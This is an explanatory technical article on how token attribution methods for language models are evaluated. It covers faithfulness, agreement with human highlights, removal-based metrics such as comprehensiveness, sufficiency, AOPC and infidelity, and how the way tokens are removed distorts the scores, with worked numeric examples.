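# Evaluating token attribution for language models: faithfulness, agreement with human judgment, and consistency

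## What token attributions are and what is asked of them

Token attribution is a way of explaining what a language model does with a particular input. It gives each piece of the input a number meant to measure how much that piece mattered to the output. The technique is part of explainable artificial intelligence, a field that developed around image and text classifiers, and several of its best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017. Developers use attributions to find out why a model goes wrong, while auditors and users want to know whether a prediction rests on sensible grounds. Evaluating attributions has become a subject of its own because the many methods often give different results for the same prediction, and there are no known correct attributions to check them against.

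### Tokens, model scores and importance scores

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a vector of numbers called an embedding. It then outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as repeated sampling from these probabilities, with each new token conditioned on all the tokens before it. A sentiment classifier works the same way, with two labels in place of a vocabulary. A chat model can also classify sentiment if the prompt asks for "positive" or "negative" and the researcher compares the logits of those two words.

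An attribution explains a single number, called the explained output. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) observes that gradient-based methods attribute a scalar such as the logit of one class or the log-likelihood of one token. This number is easy to choose for a sentiment label but not for a generated answer of several hundred tokens.

Take the sentence "A slow but moving film", and suppose that a model gives it a probability of 0.90 of being positive. The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and run the model again. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

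| Deleted token | Probability of "positive" without it | Score (drop in probability) | Score (drop in logit difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.07 | −1.28 |
| but | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| moving | 0.25 | 0.65 | 3.30 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Each column of scores is a token attribution. A positive score means that the word pushed the model towards "positive", and a negative score means that it pushed the other way. The last column uses the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". By this measure, "slow" matters nearly two fifths as much as "moving", compared with about a tenth as much when the scores use probabilities. Probabilities flatten out near 1, so a word that moves the model from 0.90 to 0.97 looks weaker than it is.

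### How the main families produce scores

Attention offers an alternative to deleting words one at a time. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, updates each position in the text by taking a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The model computes these attention weights in every run, so using them as scores takes no extra computation. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, include the raw weights of the last layer among the methods they compare. However, the weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed with their neighbours, so a high weight at the position of "moving" need not mean that the word "moving" mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, give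 this mixing as the likely reason attention often fails as an explanation.

Gradients measure how fast the explained output changes when a token's embedding changes by a tiny amount. The simplest gradient attribution scores each token by the size of its gradient. Input×gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding and sums over the embedding's dimensions, which gives a signed score. Both methods can miss an important token because the output may be flat at the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero.

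Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along a straight line from a reference input x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

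Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, is the procedure in the table above. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) presented it as a general method for language models, which erases words, phrases, embedding dimensions or hidden units and measures the effect on the model's decision. Shilpika and colleagues propose a variant for generated text. They average over every token that could replace a prompt token, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of deleting the token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its probability under that average. Leave-one-out can miss the importance of redundant words. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either would be enough for a positive verdict, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

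Methods that remove several words at once can avoid this problem. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates many copies of the input with random words missing and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and using only a small number of words. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

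Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are tokens: add them to an empty input in a random order, note how much the output changes when token i arrives, and average over all orders. As a formula, with d tokens and v(S) for the model's output when only the tokens in S are present, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

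where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. With "superb" and "wonderful", whichever comes first earns all the credit, so each gets half. Exact computation needs 2^d evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) made the idea popular under the name SHAP, together with ways of estimating the values.

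Lastly, one can ask the model itself for attributions. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) prompted ChatGPT to classify film reviews and either rate every word between −1 and 1 or list only the most important words. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and zero to everything else. These scores are sensible, but nothing in the procedure ties them to the computation behind the label. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) had models decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and also asked them how they had arrived at their scores. Different models gave largely inconsistent accounts.

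### From scores to a rationale

People who mark important words in a text usually highlight them rather than score them. To compare an attribution with such highlights, or to test it by removing words, researchers usually rank the tokens by score and keep the k highest, a set called the rationale.

For "A slow but moving film" and k = 1, the rationale is "moving". For k = 2, it depends on the ranking convention. Ranking by signed score selects the words that most support the label, "moving" and "but", while ranking by absolute size selects the words with the most influence in either direction, "moving" and "slow". Either way, the rationale discards the scores, so a word with a score of 0.65 and a word with 0.04 count the same once both are included.

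DeYoung and colleagues point out that annotators often mark enough evidence to justify a label without marking all of it. For several of their datasets, they had to collect exhaustive markings separately. A token outside a human rationale is therefore not always one that people consider irrelevant.

### Faithfulness, human alignment and consistency

Evaluations test attributions for three different properties, which are faithfulness, agreement with human judgment, and consistency. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on a given input. As Teofili and colleagues note, an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, and such explanations may be the most useful kind because they can show why the model erred. Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. Most of these tests remove tokens and measure how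 the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues recognized early on that a poor result may be due to the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural input that the test created. They found no empirical test that could distinguish these causes, so they argued for their method from axioms.

Human alignment is how closely an attribution matches the tokens that people mark as important. Many papers call this plausibility, but plausibility more properly means how convincing people find an explanation, and overlap with human highlights is only one way to measure that.

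Consistency is how far attributions stay the same when they should. Researchers vary different things to test it, so any claim of consistency should specify what was varied. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes tests that change the model's configuration and tests that perturb the input. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the attribution for a model's answer with the attribution for the explanation that the model then writes. A consistent method can still be useless, as it would be if it always gave the first token the top score. A change in the scores is also not always a fault. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that large language models can react to a missing comma. If the model's behaviour has changed, a faithful attribution should change with it.

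### Why plausibility and faithfulness must stay apart

The standard argument for separating these criteria comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation leaves the judge worse off than one that looks odd, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

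An attribution can be faithful without matching human judgment, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a sentiment classifier was trained largely on reviews from a film festival's own website, where nearly everything was positive, and learned to treat the word "festival" as praise. It labels "A dull festival film" positive. An attribution that ranks "festival" highest is faithful, but it looks wrong because any reader would have marked "dull". The classifier also labels "A superb festival film" positive because of "festival", and deleting "superb" would make no difference. An attribution that ranks "superb" highest matches the human choice but is unfaithful, and it hides the defect that a developer would most want to find.

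A model can classify text accurately by using words that people would consider irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the researchers had scored this explanation by its resemblance to human highlights, it would have scored poorly because it revealed the model's reliance on words that people would not highlight.

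Jacovi and Goldberg draw rules for testing from this separation. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Tests should not use human-provided labels either, because these reflect what people think the model ought to do. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model works.

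Some measurements suggest that faithfulness and agreement with human judgment differ in practice as well as in theory. *ICE* (2026) compared the two on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label. It scored faithfulness by how often a rationale beat random token sets of the same size. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between this score and overlap with the human highlights was below 0.04 in absolute value. This is one dataset and one faithfulness measure, and noise in that measure would also pull the correlation towards zero, but the result doesn't support using human agreement as a stand-in for faithfulness.

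Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates what the model does and loses information, so the two will always diverge on some input. Researchers can find a counterexample to any method, but they learn little from it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of the input space, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. They leave the formal measure open. On this view, a claim of faithfulness means little without the model, task and inputs used to test it.

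### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" regularly causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In integrated gradients, it means the reference input that represents the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text, and they advise checking that the model's output for this input is close to zero. In reports of experiments, "baseline" usually means a competing explanation that a method has to outperform. Huang and Chan use both meanings in one paper. Their "zero baseline" is an all-zero input, and their "random baseline" is a competing method that gives tokens random scores.

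The difference matters because attribution scores depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey show this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. Both answers are valid, since each accounts for the change in output from its own reference input. Changing the comparison baseline leaves the scores the same and can change only how we judge the method, which may do much better than random scores but worse than leave-one-out.

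## Measuring faithfulness by removing tokens

If an attribution is faithful, removing the tokens it ranks highest should change the model's output a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should change it little. Researchers introduced the main measures of this kind between 2016 and 2020, several of them for image classifiers, and still apply them to large language models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight of them into three groups. The first group measures how far the output falls when the important tokens are removed, and the second measures how close it stays to the original when only those tokens remain. The third checks whether the attribution scores predict how much the output changes when tokens are removed.

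### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined one measure of each of the first two kinds. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for the input x, and let R be a rationale. The researcher takes R out of the text, runs the model again and records the probability of the same class, even if the model now prefers another one. A further run uses R alone. The two measures are

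comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the model's prediction depended on the rationale. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low score is better, since it means that the rationale was nearly enough by itself to produce the prediction.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.90 of being positive. With invented figures, two rationales of two words each compare as follows:

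| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| the, plot | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.93 = −0.03 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |

"Acting" and "superb" do better on both measures. However, the two measures can disagree. In a review containing both "superb" and "wonderful", the rationale "superb" may be sufficient without being comprehensive, because "wonderful" keeps the probability high after "superb" is removed.

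A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues rightly regard this as a bad sign for a rationale that is supposed to support the label, but the removed words may still have influenced the output. If removing "drags" and "but" raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, comprehensiveness is −0.05, even though "drags" clearly affected the output by lowering the probability. Selecting tokens by the absolute size of their scores will sometimes put such words in the rationale and reduce its comprehensiveness. The prediction-gap measures that Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison avoid this problem by using the absolute change in the prediction.

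### From one cut-off to a curve

Both measures require fixing k, the number of tokens in the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This takes only two extra runs of the model per explanation, but the result depends on k. As k grows, comprehensiveness tends to rise and sufficiency to fall. When the rationale contains the whole text, sufficiency is zero for every attribution, including a random one. Scores for rationales of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

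To rely less on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They adapted the idea from earlier work on image classifiers, which called it the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For comprehensiveness, with B for the set of cut-offs and Rₖ for the rationale at the k-th one, the formula is

AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ [ s(x) − s(x without Rₖ) ], for k = 0, 1, …, |B|

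At k = 0 the rationale is empty and the drop is zero. Suppose that in the example the probability falls to 0.55 without "superb", to 0.40 when "acting" is also removed, and to 0.20 when "but" and "is" are removed too. The drops are 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70. Their average is 0.52, but the formula also counts the zero, and this convention lowers the score by a quarter, to 1.55/4 = 0.39.

Other papers use the same name for scores that differ more. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) averages over every step from the first token removed to the last. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) averages over removing the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. An AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.4 is therefore a different quantity in each of these papers and in the original benchmark.

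A fixed percentage also removes very different numbers of tokens from short and long texts. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so 1% is about a sixth of a token and an implementation has to round. The medical articles in another of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets average 4,761 tokens, so 1% is about 48. On long texts, averaging over every removal step includes many steps after the few decisive words have gone, when the measured drop barely changes. Edin and colleagues suspect that these steps outweigh the informative ones and push the scores towards their limits.

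One can also plot the probability itself instead of averaging its drops. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two such curves for images. For the deletion curve, they removed pixels from most to least important, recorded the probability of the original class at each step, and took the area under the curve. A faithful ranking should make the probability fall early, so a small area is good. For the insertion curve, they started from a blurred image and restored the pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. Shanklin and colleagues show that the deletion area equals s(x) minus the average drop when both use the same steps and weights. Deletion and AOPC then rank explanations for a given input identically.

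Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of pixels on a blank canvas for a balloon, and adding pixels to a blurred image creates fewer sharp edges. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value instead, because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Text has no obvious equivalent of blur, so an insertion curve for text has to start from an empty or masked sentence, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

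One reason to trust deletion more than insertion is that its first steps test the model close to the real input, while insertion begins far from it, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out. The same paper found that insertion favoured more spread-out importance maps. The result also depends on where the curve ends. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some image studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Stopping early mainly tests the top of the ranking, which is usually what a user looks at, and misses mistakes further down.

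### Counting changed labels

A simpler test records only whether the predicted label changes. The label flip rate at size k is the share of inputs for which the model predicts a different label after the k highest-scoring tokens have gone:

flip rate(k) = (number of inputs whose label changes without Rₖ) / (number of inputs)

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, average this rate over k and call the result comprehensiveness. Their version of sufficiency is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label from the rationale alone. Higher scores are better for both, but lower sufficiency is better under DeYoung and colleagues' definition, so readers have to check which definition a table uses.

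In the example, removing "acting" and "superb" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40. This flips the label, and those two words alone restore it, so the rationale passes both tests. "The" and "plot" fail both. The flip rate needs only labels, so it works with commercial models whose providers do not release probabilities. However, it is less detailed than a measure based on probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.51 does not count as a flip but a fall from 0.52 to 0.49 does, so inputs near the decision boundary can dominate the results.

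Another variant counts how many tokens the researcher must remove, starting with the most important, before the model's predicted label changes. A lower count means a more faithful attribution. This variant avoids choosing k but requires running the model more times.

### Comparing predicted changes with observed ones

All the measures so far use an attribution only to rank tokens. If a method doubled all its scores, or gave "superb" 0.35 and "acting" 0.34 instead of 0.35 and 0.10, the rationale and the result would stay the same. Other measures test the values of the scores.

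Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how the output will respond to a change in the input. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E [ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

Here φ is the list of scores, I is a random perturbation subtracted from the input, and E is the average over perturbations. The simplest version for text represents the full sentence as a list with a 1 for each token. The perturbation I then has a 1 for each token to remove and a 0 for the rest, so φ·I is the sum of the removed tokens' scores. Lower infidelity is better.

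Suppose a method gives "superb" 0.35, "acting" 0.10, "but" 0.02, "plot" −0.05, "drags" −0.12 and every other word zero. Three removals from the example produce these errors:

| Removed words | Predicted drop (sum of scores) | Observed drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| the, plot | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.0004 |
| drags, but | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |

If these are the only perturbations and all are equally likely, infidelity is the average of the last column, 0.0018. Doubling every score would raise it to 0.062.

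Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined, uses the same two columns but ignores their scale. The researcher fixes a subset size, draws random subsets S of that size, replaces their tokens with reference values, and computes the Pearson correlation between predicted and observed drops:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , s(x) − s(x without S) )

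For the three pairs above, the correlation is 0.999, and doubling all the scores doesn't change it. This suits methods whose scores have no natural unit, such as attention weights. But one pair with a very large effect can keep the correlation high even when other scores are wrong. If the method had wrongly given "drags" a score of +0.08, the correlation would still be 0.95. A real test would use more pairs. The eight-word sentence has only 28, but a text of 100 tokens has about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets of 20, so researchers have to sample. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may then be inaccurate.

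The attribution with the lowest possible infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations, and Yeh and colleagues worked out which one it is for several choices. It is leave-one-out if the researcher always removes a single token, the Shapley value if the removed sets have random sizes with a particular weighting, and the gradient if the perturbations are very small changes to one input coordinate at a time. Leave-one-out is therefore guaranteed to have the lowest infidelity in an experiment that removes single tokens, so researchers learn nothing about it from that result.

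The scores must also suit the test. A gradient is a rate of change, while input×gradient and integrated gradients estimate a total change. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing these two kinds of score separately. In the token-removal version above, a raw gradient would do badly simply because it is in the wrong unit.

Even the best scores cannot always reach an infidelity of zero. Suppose a model's output does not change when either "superb" or "wonderful" is removed alone but falls by 1 when both are removed, and the three removals are equally likely. The best-fitting scores are ⅓ for each word, with an infidelity of 1/9. Shapley values give each word ½, with an infidelity of 1/6. No pair of word scores can match all three results, because the effect of removing one word depends on whether the other is present. Part of an infidelity score can therefore come from the model, regardless of the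 attribution method.

### Tokens or words, probabilities or logits

A model may split "superb" into two tokens, say "sup" and "erb". If only "sup" is in the top k, deleting it leaves "erb", which is not a word, and the change in output may be due partly to that fragment. Researchers can avoid this by removing whole words, but then they have to choose how to combine the scores of each word's tokens. Suppose "sup" and "erb" each score 0.3 and "acting" scores 0.4. Adding the token scores gives "superb" 0.6 and ranks it first, while taking their mean or maximum gives it 0.3 and ranks "acting" first.

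The problem is worse when a study compares models, because they split text differently. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama-3 has one of 128,256. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens per word, so the top 10% of tokens can cover different portions of the same review. Tropeano and colleagues score the task instructions along with the text to be classified, so longer instructions also increase the number of tokens in the top 10%.

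The explained output can be a probability or a logit. For a classifier with two labels, the difference between their logits is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the explained label. Measured by this difference, "acting" and "superb" have a comprehensiveness of 2.60 and a sufficiency of 0.46, while "the" and "plot" have −0.39 and 2.82. The two rationales rank in the same order as with probabilities. With two labels, this is always true for a single input and a single k, because the logit difference rises whenever the probability does.

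When results are averaged over inputs, the ranking of two methods can depend on whether the drop is measured in probabilities or logits. Suppose removing method A's rationales lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 on one input and from 0.60 to 0.50 on another, while removing method B's lowers it from 0.99 to 0.98 and from 0.60 to 0.40. B has the larger average drop in probability (0.105 against 0.095), but A has the larger average drop in logits (1.40 against 0.76), because logits give more weight to A's larger effect on the first input, where the probability starts near 1. Either measure is acceptable, but a paper should report which it used, and a result that holds for only one of them is weak.

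### Scores from different models

A probability that starts at 0.55 cannot fall by more than 0.55, so a hesitant model has less room for a high comprehensiveness score than a confident one. Edin and colleagues show that the attainable range also depends on how a model combines its inputs, even when the starting output is the same. They use two toy models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

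f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1. Since they are linear, the correct attribution for each is its list of coefficients. Removing the inputs of f₁ in the correct order produces drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness averaged over every step is 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the average is 0.90. Sufficiency is 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model looks better explained on both measures because it relies on fewer inputs.

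Interactions between words have a similar effect. If a model needs only one of two words, removing the first changes nothing and the average drop stays low, whereas if it needs both, removing either one produces the full drop. In Edin and colleagues' examples, the highest attainable comprehensiveness was 0.60 for a model that needed only one word and 0.925 for a model that needed both.

The same thing happens in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared raw scores across models, some of which claimed to have made models easier to explain.

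Their correction, Normalized AOPC, places each score between the lowest and highest that any ordering of the tokens could achieve for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For f₁ the limits are 0.50 and 0.75, and for f₂ they are 0.35 and 0.90. Both correct attributions now get a comprehensiveness of 1, as they should, and a sufficiency of 0.

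Finding the limits is hard because an exact search tries every order in which the tokens could be removed, and a text of 12 tokens has 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which builds up the orders one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. This takes about B × N² runs of the model for N tokens, compared with N for ordinary AOPC. With B = 5 and 100 tokens, that is 50,000 runs, or about a minute for BERT on a modern graphics processor. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000.

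Normalization changed the ranking of models far more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings from raw and normalized scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On the longer texts, the correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods but fell as low as 0.25 for models. Researchers can therefore usually skip the extra computation when choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one model, but they need it to claim that one model has more faithful explanations than another.

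A normalized score still depends on how the researcher removes tokens, because the search for the limits uses the same altered texts. Normalization also does not explain the remaining differences between models. With the best attribution method on longer Yelp reviews, normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well than BERT does, but they did not test this. They also suspect that label-flip measures share the original flaw, since a model that relies on few words will change its label sooner.

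### A recent application: models with attention layers removed

Tropeano and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how shrinking a model by removing attention layers affects explanations of its outputs. These layers require a lot of computation, and removing some of them often does little harm to accuracy. The study covered five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 and two sizes of Qwen-3) and eight datasets of questions, sentiment and inference. The researchers removed up to 16 attention layers one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least. At each stage they computed LIME and SHAP scores for 200 examples per dataset, averaged over three random seeds. The experiments took more than 6,000 GPU hours.

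They concluded that removing layers tends to make explanations less faithful, often without a matching loss of accuracy. By their count, this held for all 16 combinations of dataset and attribution method for Mistral and for both Qwen models, but for only 11 with Llama-2 and 8 with Llama-3. Agreement between the attributions and words that people had marked as relevant changed much less. The most striking case is Llama-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with LIME as the attribution method:

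| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer hardly changed accuracy, but comprehensiveness fell by three quarters and sufficiency became much worse, so accuracy evidently does not predict these scores. With four layers removed, including that first one, both scores were almost back to their original values, so they do not decline steadily as more layers are removed.

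It is harder to tell whether the explanations got worse. Each shortened model is a different model, and the main results are raw scores, so the range of attainable scores may have changed as well as the quality of the attributions. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Removing layers lowered the models' average confidence, which tends to shrink both measures. In many cases sufficiency fell, which by definition is an improvement. They interpret the drop in both measures as a sign that the models rely less on the highlighted words, even though those words are still enough for the prediction. But a less confident model could produce the same pattern with equally good explanations.

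Some results don't fit the general conclusion. On the film-review dataset SST-2, removing 16 layers lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 0.776 to 0.491, about chance for two labels. Comprehensiveness improved from 0.105 to 0.238, while sufficiency worsened from 0.097 to 0.248. Perhaps the broken model's output changed more when words were removed, which would raise both numbers. That would be a simpler explanation than LIME describing the broken model better in one respect and worse in another.

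Normalizing the scores separately for each shortened model would help decide between these readings, but it would take a lot of compute. Finding both limits for a single 300-token prompt with a beam of 5 takes about 450,000 model runs, and the study has up to 17 versions of each of its five models.

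## How the way tokens are removed changes the score

Removal tests run the model on text with words missing, which can be unlike anything in its training data. For example, deleting "acting" and "superb" from "The plot drags but the acting is superb" leaves "The plot drags but the is", which no reviewer would write. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the two words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the broken sentence. The size of the fall also depends on whether the researcher deletes the words, masks them or replaces them with something else.

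### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

When a classifier does worse on altered inputs, it is hard to tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar kind of input is the cause. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised the best-known version of this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think a stronger argument is needed. They point out that when a researcher replaces some words and a single trained model's output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. Asking what the model would have done if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

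Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On out-of-distribution inputs, however, the model's output also depends on its random starting weights, the order of the training examples and technical settings. They imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, the researcher replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in the training data. Each word's score is then the output for that word minus the output for the placeholder.

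Suppose, with invented figures, that two training runs both give "fine" a 0.75 probability of being positive, but the first gives the placeholder 0.50 and the second gives it 0.80. "Fine" then scores 0.25 in the first run and −0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word. Both scores measure a real change in output, but they partly reflect how each training run happened to treat the placeholder. This also affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency whenever they rely on inputs containing the placeholder.

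### What each removal operator distorts

The main removal operators do the following to the example sentence:

| Removal operator | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The plot drags but the is | Broken grammar, a shorter text and new neighbours |
| Mask or padding token | The plot drags but the ___ is ___ | A placeholder that may be new to the model in this setting |
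| Zeroed embedding | The same gaps, filled with vectors of zeros | A vector that belongs to no word |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but no position can draw on the two words | Attention shifts to the remaining words |
| Fluent replacement | The plot drags but the music is loud | New words with their own influence |

Deleting some words disrupts a sentence's grammar more than deleting others. Dropping "very" from "very funny" leaves natural English, but dropping "is" from a sentence usually does not. Function words may therefore get credit for keeping a sentence grammatical. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" shrinking to "movie bad", and argues that a classifier trained on natural text is unreliable on such fragments.

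Placeholders keep every other word in position, but they work best if the model has learned what they stand for. BERT learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, although ordinary fine-tuning for classification does not use masks. Most chat models are autoregressive, meaning they learned only to predict the next token, and they have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) points out that such models never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as an absence of information.

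Fluent replacement avoids broken text but adds words that can themselves affect the output. If "loud" replaces "superb", the output reflects both the loss of praise and the effect of "loud". Mihaila and colleagues note that free paraphrasing is worse because it can change grammar, vocabulary and tone together. They instead have a language model fill only the gaps and keep all other words unchanged. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the predicted label and half to push the prediction towards another label. They also had to forbid synonyms because the language model tended to replace "terrible" with "poor".

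Mihaila and colleagues use these texts to create attributions, not to evaluate them. In a faithfulness test, the instructions for writing the replacements could largely determine the result. Almost any rationale would produce a small drop if the replacements were written to keep the label, and a large one if they were written to reverse it.

Hase and colleagues compared five operators for removing tokens. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2, and used each operator to remove the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens. Because the missing tokens were the same, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each operator's output was. Blocked attention and the mask token gave the highest accuracy. The largest gap between the better of these two and the third-best operator ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage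 points, depending on the model and dataset. Zeroed embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Averaging the prediction over replacements proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

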